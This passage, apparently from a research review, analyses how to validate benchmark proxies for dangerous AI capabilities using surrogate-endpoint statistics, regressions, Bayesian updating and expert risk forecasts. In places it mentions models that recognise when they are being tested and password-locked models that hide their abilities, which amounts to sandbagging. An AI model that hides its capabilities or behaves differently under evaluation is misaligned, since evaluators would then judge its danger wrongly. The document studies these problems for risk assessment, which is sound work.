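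Few surrogates are likely to meet Prentice's criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the requirement as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and Molenberghs (2002) notes that researchers cannot easily verify the criteria. Many statisticians instead ask how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome across many trials. Each trial contributes one point, and the usual summary is R², the share of the variation in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the surrogate accounts for. Weir and Taylor (2022) review these methods in *Informed decision‐making*.

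A correlation between patients within one trial is weaker evidence, because fitter patients may do better on both measures even if changing the surrogate helps no one. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, counts a surrogate among the strongest only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate that predicted the outcome and still misled doctors. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so giving them drugs to suppress those beats seemed reasonable. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed to a drug or a placebo.

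Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

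The drugs probably killed patients through a mechanism that the surrogate did not measure. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can start a dangerous rhythm in tissue that is short of blood. They also argue that doctors later applied the result too widely. Doctors avoided flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease, although most of the trial's patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack and most had weakened hearts. Both negative and positive results about a surrogate apply most securely to people like those in the study.

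### How well the comparison fits AI

In the AI version, Z is the model that people use, S is its score on a benchmark, and T is what people achieve with it. Prentice's requirement would mean that two models with the same score always give people the same help. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because two models could tie on a biology test even though one explains failed experiments much better.

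Weir and Taylor list three ways in which surrogates fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

- The surrogate may only accompany the outcome without causing it. A benchmark score and uplift may both rise because models are improving generally.
- The outcome may have several causes, of which the surrogate reflects one. A model might help a novice mainly by planning the work, which a knowledge test would miss.
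- The treatment may have effects that nobody measured. In the laboratory trial, models recommended incorrect DNA sequences, which could cancel out good advice elsewhere.

The rule that each trial contributes one point also applies here, so the laboratory trial, despite its 153 participants, supplies only one point for relating benchmark scores to uplift. The trial found that a reasoning test predicted participants' success at cell culture, but researchers need to know about differences between models.

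The comparison with medicine fails in an important respect, because medical researchers can eventually count deaths, while AI evaluators cannot measure the target capability. Even the laboratory trial is therefore a surrogate. Evaluators can test whether benchmark scores predict laboratory results, but they cannot test whether laboratory results predict harm, so they have to argue for that link.

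A benchmark that predicts laboratory uplift well may still predict the ability to cause harm poorly. Suppose that benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with laboratory uplift, and that laboratory uplift correlates at 0.7 with the ability to cause harm. If benchmark scores were related to that ability only through what the laboratory trial measures, the correlation between the two would be 0.49. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from about zero to one.

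A developer may also replace a model within months, whereas a drug is the same ten years after its trial. Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested, which no drug can do.

### Vaccaro and colleagues' validation method

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most explicit proposal for validating proxies. They want researchers to measure how similar a proxy is to the dangerous task, and to learn from experience how similar two tasks must be for results on one to predict results on the other.

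They describe each task with 18 numbers. Four concern the thinking involved, such as its complexity and the expertise it needs. Six concern fields of knowledge, four concern resources, and four concern risk, such as how easily others would detect the activity and whether anyone could reverse its effects. If **p** is the list for the proxy, **t** the list for the target and **w** a list of weights, the similarity between them is

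S = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ / (Σ wᵢpᵢ × Σ wᵢtᵢ)

A logistic model then converts the similarity into the chance that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

To estimate β₀ and β₁, researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and record which proxies predicted their targets well enough. For now, Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with assumed values of 0.75 and 1.59. Their example compares designing a protocol to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. They report a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

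Nobody can reproduce the 0.78, because the paper does not include the weights used to calculate it. A more basic fault in the formula is that doubling every weight halves the similarity, even though the relative importance of the 18 features stays the same. This happens because the numerator doubles while the denominator quadruples. The table shows the effect using the paper's own ratings of the two tasks.

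| How to calculate similarity | Similarity | Chance that the proxy is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, every weight 1 | 0.06 | 70% |
| Published formula, equal weights adding up to 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| Published result, weights not given | 0.78 | 88% |
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 0.90 | 90% |
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.42 | 81% |
| No similarity at all | 0 | 68% |

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare lists of this kind. With weights, it is

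S = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ / √(Σ wᵢpᵢ² × Σ wᵢtᵢ²)

Cosine similarity doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, and it always gives a task a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. But it distinguishes tasks poorly when every rating is positive. An imaginary task rated 0.5 on all 18 features has a similarity of 0.91 with the protein task, slightly more than the real target's 0.90. Correlation avoids this problem by comparing how each task's ratings differ from their own average, and it gives the protein task and the real target a similarity of only 0.42.

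A single similarity score can also obscure where tasks differ. The two tasks have a cosine similarity of 0.99 on the 14 features for thinking, knowledge and resources, but 0.65 on the four risk features. Researchers choose proxies because they are safe, so proxies will often differ from the dangerous tasks on the risk features. Some of these features may barely affect how hard a task is, but avoiding detection can account for much of the difficulty of a real attack.

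With the assumed logistic values, the model would rate almost any proxy as likely to be valid. A proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and a perfect match would have a 91% chance. A useful model would give a proxy with no similarity a chance close to zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues also give two different standards for validity. In the main text they ask for an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. In the appendix they recommend a correlation of 0.25, or an R² of about 0.06. A proxy could meet this lower standard while leaving 94% of the variation in uplift unexplained. Expressed as R², IQWiG's standard for a highly reliable surrogate is about twelve times as high as the one in the appendix.

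Medicine's standard may be too demanding for an early warning, which evaluators need only to decide when to look more closely. But a correlation of 0.25 is far too weak to support a claim that a model is safe. There is no accepted figure for how strong the correlation must be, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus across the whole field.

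The data collection procedure also needs fixing. Researchers cannot compute a correlation from one uplift measurement on a proxy and one on its target, so they would have to measure both tasks with several AI models before they could call the pair valid or invalid. Because they cannot measure uplift on the dangerous task itself, they would have to fit the logistic model to pairs of safe tasks and assume that it still works when one of the tasks is dangerous.

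Vaccaro and colleagues, however, call this an example implementation and say that researchers should settle the features, weights and definitions by experiment. These faults are therefore reasons to avoid using the published numbers, not to reject the idea. If evaluators rated tasks openly on a common set of features, they would at least have to say in what respects a proxy resembles the harm, and critics could dispute each rating.

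### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a regression that predicts uplift directly from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much the predicted uplift changes when the corresponding score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials. For a new model, a developer would run the benchmarks and calculate the predicted uplift. The developer would run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a preset limit.

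The formula needs a constant term. Without one, it predicts an uplift ratio of zero for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, which would mean that nobody using the model succeeds. A useless model should have a ratio close to 1. The regression also can't include trials in which nobody succeeded without a model, because their ratio is infinite, and these may be the trials that matter most.

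A lack of data is a bigger obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks, and only five of them gave an uplift ratio.

| Evaluation | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans to acquire biological weapons, from its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, plans to acquire biological weapons, from its report on Claude 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5, Sonnet 4 1.7, Opus 4 2.5 |
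| Anthropic, reconstructing a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.32, Opus 4 1.82, Opus 4.5 1.97 |
| RAND, planning biological attacks | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, research tasks related to biological threats | 1.15 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial of acquisition planning and 1.5 in another. This difference between trials is three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 within the second trial. Different participants or grading may explain it, but a regression would still have to separate the effect of the model from variation this large.

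The two large studies from February 2026 would add little to the regression because their participants could use several models, so it is unclear which model's benchmark scores to include.

Researchers would need about 98 pairs of results for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, by a standard approximation. Detecting a stronger correlation would take fewer pairs. If researchers observed a correlation of 0.95, about 15 trials would be enough to meet the German standard for a highly reliable surrogate. Those trials would take about 15 years at SecureBio's estimate of one large trial a year.

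### When all the scores rise together

Better models tend to be better at most things, so their benchmark scores rise together. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even scores on safety benchmarks often track general capability. A regression therefore cannot identify which benchmark measures the ability that helps people. If researchers fit one to trials with three models, for example, its predictions could be wrong for a fourth model whose developer removed most of the biology from its training data.

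| Model | Biology score | Reasoning score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 1.2 measured |
| Second | 40 | 50 | 1.6 measured |
| Third | 60 | 70 | 2.0 measured |
| Fourth | 20 | 90 | 1.2 or 2.4 predicted |

Two equations for uplift (U) fit the first three models perfectly: U = 0.8 + 0.02 × biology score and U = 0.6 + 0.02 × reasoning score. For the fourth model, the first equation predicts the lowest uplift of the series and the second predicts the highest. Researchers learn more from testing unusual models, such as one that is strong in reasoning but weak in biology. More trials of ordinary models would not help much, because their biology and reasoning scores would keep rising together.

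Predictions for stronger models are even riskier, because they lie outside the range of the data. A saturated benchmark stays near 100% while uplift continues to grow, so the predicted uplift stops rising when accurate predictions are most needed. Abilities can also appear suddenly, as success on the Zero Energy range did.

Weir and Taylor describe a scheme used by medical agencies in which evidence from trials of one class of treatment may no longer count as the strongest kind when researchers apply it to another class. Evaluators could likewise treat a regression as weaker evidence when a new model differs in kind from those in the trials, for example because it can run laboratory software itself. They should also test the regression the way they will use it, by fitting it to older models and predicting the results of the newest. Leaving out models at random is an easier test, because the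 data usually include both weaker and stronger models than the one left out.

### Setting a cut-off for a new trial

Evaluators can decide whether a new trial is necessary without an exact prediction. Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on a surrogate from which researchers can conclude that a treatment also affects the outcome. Safety evaluators would want the reverse, the largest uplift on a cheap test at which they can still conclude that laboratory uplift is below some limit.

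One of the models in Weir and Taylor's review suggests how to calculate it. For each past trial, let γ be the effect on the surrogate and θ the effect on the outcome. Then

θ = α + βγ + error

where the error has a standard deviation of τ. A good surrogate has an α of zero and a β different from zero. A perfect one would also have a τ of zero, so that all the points lie on a line.

Suppose that γ and θ are the natural logarithms of the uplift ratios on a written test and in the laboratory, and that past trials give an α of 0, a β of 0.3 and a τ of 0.15. To be 95% confident that a model less than doubles success in the laboratory, evaluators need

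0.3γ + 1.645 × 0.15 < ln 2

This holds when the uplift ratio on the written test is below about 4.4. If τ were 0.3, the cut-off would fall to about 1.9. More scatter around the line makes the written test much less useful, even if the average relationship stays the same. With only a few trials, evaluators would also be unsure of α, β and τ, which would lower the cut-off further.

If developers run trials only when the prediction is high, they will never find the models that the proxy test wrongly cleared. They therefore also need to spot-check some models with low predictions.

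### Ability profiles

Other research predicts whether a model will succeed on an unfamiliar question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for each level.

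They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its profile. For example, if there were only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

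Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each AI system to predict its successes from the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They report the model's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

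| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error | Failures also flagged when catching 95% of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 59% |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 66% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 | 76% |

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the paper, and assumes that the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, an evaluator who wanted to catch 95% of the tasks a model can do would also have to flag about three-quarters of the tasks it cannot do.

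The method still did well compared with the alternatives. On familiar tasks, it matched a language model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question. The language model took 300 hours to train on a specialised processor, while their method took four seconds on a laptop chip. On tasks left out of training, their method was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.79. When they left out whole benchmarks, the alternatives lost much more accuracy than their method did. These figures come from the 2025 preprint; according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

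Ability profiles could help with two of the problems above. They provide a tested way to rate a proxy and a dangerous task on the same scales, whereas the ratings in Vaccaro and colleagues' example were hypothetical. They also partly separate abilities that ordinary benchmark scores combine. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved a lot in models trained to reason step by step. Researchers might therefore be able to use a regression on profiles to distinguish between explanations that they can't tell apart with a regression on benchmark scores.

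The same study also found that, within two families of models, abilities improved only marginally from the second-largest model to the largest. Zhou and colleagues argue that trends in ability are more trustworthy than trends in benchmark scores, which flatten near 100% and depend on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. But a curve based on model size would miss improvements from other sources, such as step-by-step reasoning, so it is a poor basis for predicting when a capability will arrive.

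The evidence has further gaps for dangerous capabilities. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11, and today's strongest models are reasoning models. The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is several generations old. Zhou and colleagues had few questions hard enough for the best models and few tasks that required acting over many steps. Their method also needs a profile of the model first, so it can predict how an existing model will do on new tasks but not what the next model will be able to do.

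The main limitation of ability profiles is that they predict a model's own success on questions with known answers. They have no scale for hands-on skill and do not account for the person who has to use the model's advice. Researchers would need new trials to find out whether ability profiles predict uplift better than ordinary benchmarks do.

Other researchers have begun to build on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of benchmark questions that cost less to run. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the original paper hopes to extend the method to propensities, but acknowledges that they are probably biased in its favour.

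### When developers optimise for the proxy

Even a well-validated proxy can stop working once developers try to improve their scores on it. In the mildest case, a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of hazardous knowledge. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest will be about 1.87 standard deviations below the average. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with real danger, the released version will on average be only 0.93 standard deviations less dangerous than average. With a correlation of 0.25, the improvement is 0.47 standard deviations, a quarter of the difference in score.

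Training directly on the proxy can be worse, because it can break the relationship that made the proxy useful. A developer might train a model to give wrong answers to questions like those in WMDP and present the lower score as a reduction in danger. But the model could still have the ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models did. A regression that used those models' lowered scores would have predicted little uplift.

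The CAST drugs similarly improved the measurement without improving what it stood for. Medical trials suggest that surrogates also tend to overstate a treatment's benefit in less dramatic cases. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which effects were 28% to 48% larger, on average, when trials used surrogate endpoints rather than outcomes that matter to patients. Some of that gap may come from differences in the treatments tested and in which trials were chosen.

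Developers also train models in ways that raise scores, because they want models that do well in biology and programming. Some of this training may add little to what a model can do outside the benchmark, so a high score may overstate the danger, just as a low score after safety training may understate it. If a developer does both kinds of training, old trials become a poor guide to what a high or low score means.

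Vaccaro and colleagues hope that their regression will encourage researchers to create benchmarks that predict uplift well. But developers who wanted to avoid a trial could also use it to see which scores to lower. Evaluators can limit this by keeping the predictive tests private and separate from those that developers use during training. If a developer has trained a model specifically to score lower, evaluators should stop relying on the old relationship between score and uplift, fine-tune the model to see whether the ability returns, and measure uplift again with people.

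## Estimating risk from a test result

A proxy that sometimes misses a dangerous capability still gives a developer some information. How much depends on the proxy's sensitivity, which is the chance that it flags a model that has the capability, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags a model that doesn't.

Suppose that, before testing, a developer sees a 20% chance that its new model has a certain dangerous capability. The test has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 100 models like this one, 20 would have the capability, and the test would flag 14 of them and miss 6. Of the 80 models without it, the test would flag 8 and clear 72. A clean result therefore puts the new model in a group of 78, of which 6 have the capability, so the chance falls from 20% to about 8%. In general,

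P(capability | clean result) = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

where q is the chance before the test, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. If the sensitivity were 95%, the test would miss only 1 of the 20, and a clean result would leave a chance of 1 in 73, or about 1%.

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, 50% sensitivity | After a clean result, 70% sensitivity | After a clean result, 95% sensitivity |
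|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 12% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 36% | 25% | 5.3% |

Two people who disagree before the test can still disagree after it. After a negative result on a test with a sensitivity of 70%, someone who started at 5% ends below 2%, while someone who started at 50% ends at 25%.

If the test flags the model instead, the chance that it has the capability rises from 20% to 64%, because 14 of the 22 flagged models have it. A flag from an easy test is much weaker evidence. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, a flag raises the chance only to 28%, while a clean result lowers it to 3%. The blog Planned Obsolescence complained that biology tests have this limitation, since failing one suggests that a model is safe but succeeding doesn't settle whether it is dangerous.

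A second clean result helps only if the two tests miss different models. If their errors are independent, two clean results from tests with 70% sensitivity reduce the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 2.7%. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because the evaluators used the same inadequate tools, the chance stays at about 8%.

### Why evaluators rarely know the sensitivity

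Doctors can measure a test's sensitivity by trying it on patients known to have the disease. AI evaluators would need models known to have the dangerous capability, and confirming this would usually require the direct test that the proxy was meant to avoid. To show with 95% confidence that the proxy's sensitivity is at least 95%, they would need 59 such models, and the proxy would have to flag every one.

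Password-locked models give evaluators known cases of hidden abilities, but researchers hid those abilities on purpose. For ordinary models, Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do.

Sensitivity also depends on which models developers test. A test may catch every model far above a capability threshold but miss half of those just above it, where the decision is hardest. A sensitivity estimate from one generation of models may not hold for the next, particularly if newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

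A developer could still give a range. If it believes the test's sensitivity is between 50% and 95%, a clean result reduces a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous capability to between 1% and 12%. Publishing that range would be more honest than announcing that the model had passed.

### From a capability to expected harm

Even if a developer knew for certain that a model had a capability, it would not know how much harm to expect. That also depends on how many people try to cause the harm, how often they would succeed, what defences they meet and how bad a success would be. A simple version is

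expected harm per year = N × p × (1 − d) × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, p is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody tried to stop it, d is the chance that defences stop an attempt that would otherwise work, and h is the average harm from a success.

For an invented threat, let N be 10, p be 1% and d be 50%. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success, which gives 0.05 expected successes a year, or one every 20 years. To estimate the risk with a model's help, multiply this rate by the model's uplift ratio. The pooled analysis of the laboratory trial with novices put that ratio between 0.74 and 2.62, which would give between 0.037 and 0.13 expected successes a year, or between one every 27 years and one every eight, approximately.

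Everything in this calculation except the uplift interval is invented, and using the interval here requires several assumptions:

- The attackers gain as much from models as the trial's novices did, and the models are no better than those of mid-2025.
- A ratio estimated for a typical harmless laboratory task also holds for a whole attack, including the parts that the trial left out.
- The model doesn't change the number of attempts, the defences or the harm from each success.

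The result is sensitive to these assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.05 |
| Uplift ratio of 0.74 | 0.037 |
| Uplift ratio of 2.62 | 0.13 |
| Ratio of 2.62, and twice as many people try | 0.26 |
| Ratio of 2.62, and defences stop 75% of attempts | 0.066 |
| Ratio of 2.62 on each of three independent steps | 0.90 |

Better defences could cancel most of the uplift without any change to the model. But if the attack has three independent steps and the model helps equally with each, the ratio for the whole attack is 2.62³, or about 18. The number of attempts may be the most uncertain input. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 a year, the expected number of successes ranges from 0.0037 to 1.3, and a larger laboratory trial would do little to narrow that range.

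### Expert estimates of cyber risk

Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for nuclear power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out.

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has produced the most detailed attempt in cybersecurity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the economic damage. They broke the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and asked for the probability of each step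 given success at the previous one.

The baseline figures, which come from historical data and expert review, are for attackers who get no real help from AI. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from two benchmarks with 40 tasks each: Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which consists of real vulnerabilities that companies had paid researchers to find.

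Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and nine accepted. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. The experts gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They then combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert.

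The best models of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A model that could solve every task on both benchmarks increased it further. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, which suggests that a developer who looks only at the chance of success could miss much of the effect.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Some also made puzzling estimates. One gave a value one third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was.

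Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage cuts the estimated total risk by a factor of eight. For some levels of AI ability, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. The scenarios that relied on Claude may therefore understate the risk, unless the human experts overstated it.

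Two other results should make readers cautious. In the scenarios about espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Claude attributed this to unreliable tools hindering the attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found that Claude's estimates often had narrower ranges than the baseline. A narrower range can leave out a small chance of a huge loss, which lowers the average even if the typical loss stays the same. The largest increase from current AI was in phishing, which depends on deceiving people, a skill that neither benchmark tests.

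Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link benchmark scores to changes in these factors, so they could not check the accuracy of their estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help to rank risks. Even ranking them seems optimistic, because the way Claude expressed its uncertainty may have reversed the direction of an effect. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. The models also leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities, both of which could make the estimates too high.

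### Forecasts of biological risk

For biology, researchers have mostly asked people to estimate the probability of a disaster directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The respondents then gave new estimates for each of thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

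The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This links a test result to a risk much more directly than most developers do. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25%, but they thought it would fall to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

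Most of the study's participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Experts who misjudged the speed of AI progress could still be right about the danger, but their error weakens the case for relying on them to predict when stronger safeguards will become necessary.

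FRI later surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial with novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports how well each group predicted the result.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with models |
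|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology. The two checks show that experts can err in both directions, since they expected AI to pass a written test later than it did and to help people in a laboratory more than it did.

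Respondents also disagreed widely about the risk itself. Their median forecast for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. However, respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which may have brought their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

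The second survey fits poorly with the first. By the time FRI ran it, o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the median was back at 0.3%, even though the second survey defined disaster slightly more broadly. Different people took part, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, a developer who had taken the 1.5% literally would have concluded that the risk had risen fivefold, and the later respondents apparently did not think so.

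FRI also asked how the results of a repeat trial would change respondents' forecasts. The median forecast was 0.3% if models again gave no large benefit and 0.7% if they made success five times as likely. Respondents therefore expected the risk to rise less than proportionally with laboratory uplift. Their answers would make sense if novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and other causes, such as accidents at professional laboratories, accounted for the rest. Multiplying only the novices' part by five would raise the total to 0.7%. Multiplying the entire risk by a trial's uplift ratio can greatly overstate the effect.

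Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, avoids this by dividing the risk into parts. He considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and estimates how many people could do it, how many would try, how often an attack would spread and how many people would die. In his scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

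In that scenario, the number of people who could make such a virus and avoid being stopped rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, largely because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it. His estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

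The table compares these estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | What AI does | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Matches a top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | Makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Helps with both laboratory work and planning | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
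| Righetti's eleven reviewers, median | As above | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weaker support than it seems because the reviewers could see Righetti's analysis. He was also one of the researchers on the first study, and FRI helped with his survey.

Experience will not settle which estimate is right either. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

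### Setting a threshold without a reliable estimate

Regulators in some industries limit risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead and treat them as a stand-in for risk. The estimates above help explain why. If a regulator limited the annual risk of an epidemic to 0.5%, Righetti's interval for his AI scenario would be compatible with both meeting the limit and exceeding it 26 times over.

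Developers therefore need a rule for acting on uncertain results. One option is a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the one that would indicate danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and failures of safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart note that Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework also included safety buffers.

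A margin leads to more false alarms. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the sensitivity of the test in the first example from 70% to 95%, but raises its false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%. Out of 100 models, the developer would miss one dangerous model instead of six, but would restrict 32 harmless ones instead of eight. To set a margin, the developer also needs some idea of how large the error could be. No reasonable margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's gains with the Naptime tools.

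Another option, which Anthropic and other developers chose in 2025, is to turn on safeguards as a precaution whenever tests can't rule a capability out. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm, they are worth having when

chance of the capability × expected harm if the model has it > cost of the safeguards

After a clean result from the test with 70% sensitivity, the remaining chance is 1 in 13, so safeguards are justified if the harm would be more than 13 times the burden they impose. With 95% sensitivity, the harm would have to be more than 73 times that burden. A possible epidemic could easily meet either condition. The burden falls mainly on legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the model refuses. A developer that has already turned on its safeguards also has less reason to pay for research on whether it needs them.

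The strictest option is to require positive evidence of safety before a developer can proceed. Barnett and Thiergart favour a version of this, in which development stops if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. This option would protect people best if the tests are missing dangerous capabilities, but developers could rarely satisfy it with current evidence. To reduce the estimated chance that a model has a dangerous capability from 20% to below 1%, using a single test with a 10% false-alarm rate, a developer would need a sensitivity of more than 96%. Demonstrating that sensitivity with 95% confidence would take about 81 models that definitely have the capability, and the test would have to flag all of them. A regulator that required this proof would block many harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

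Each of these rules can also fail gradually if developers compare a new model only with the previous one. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 20% would multiply it by about six, although no single release would look alarming. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several different baselines, including their own earlier models and those of competitors. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of a particular year, would show the accumulated increase.

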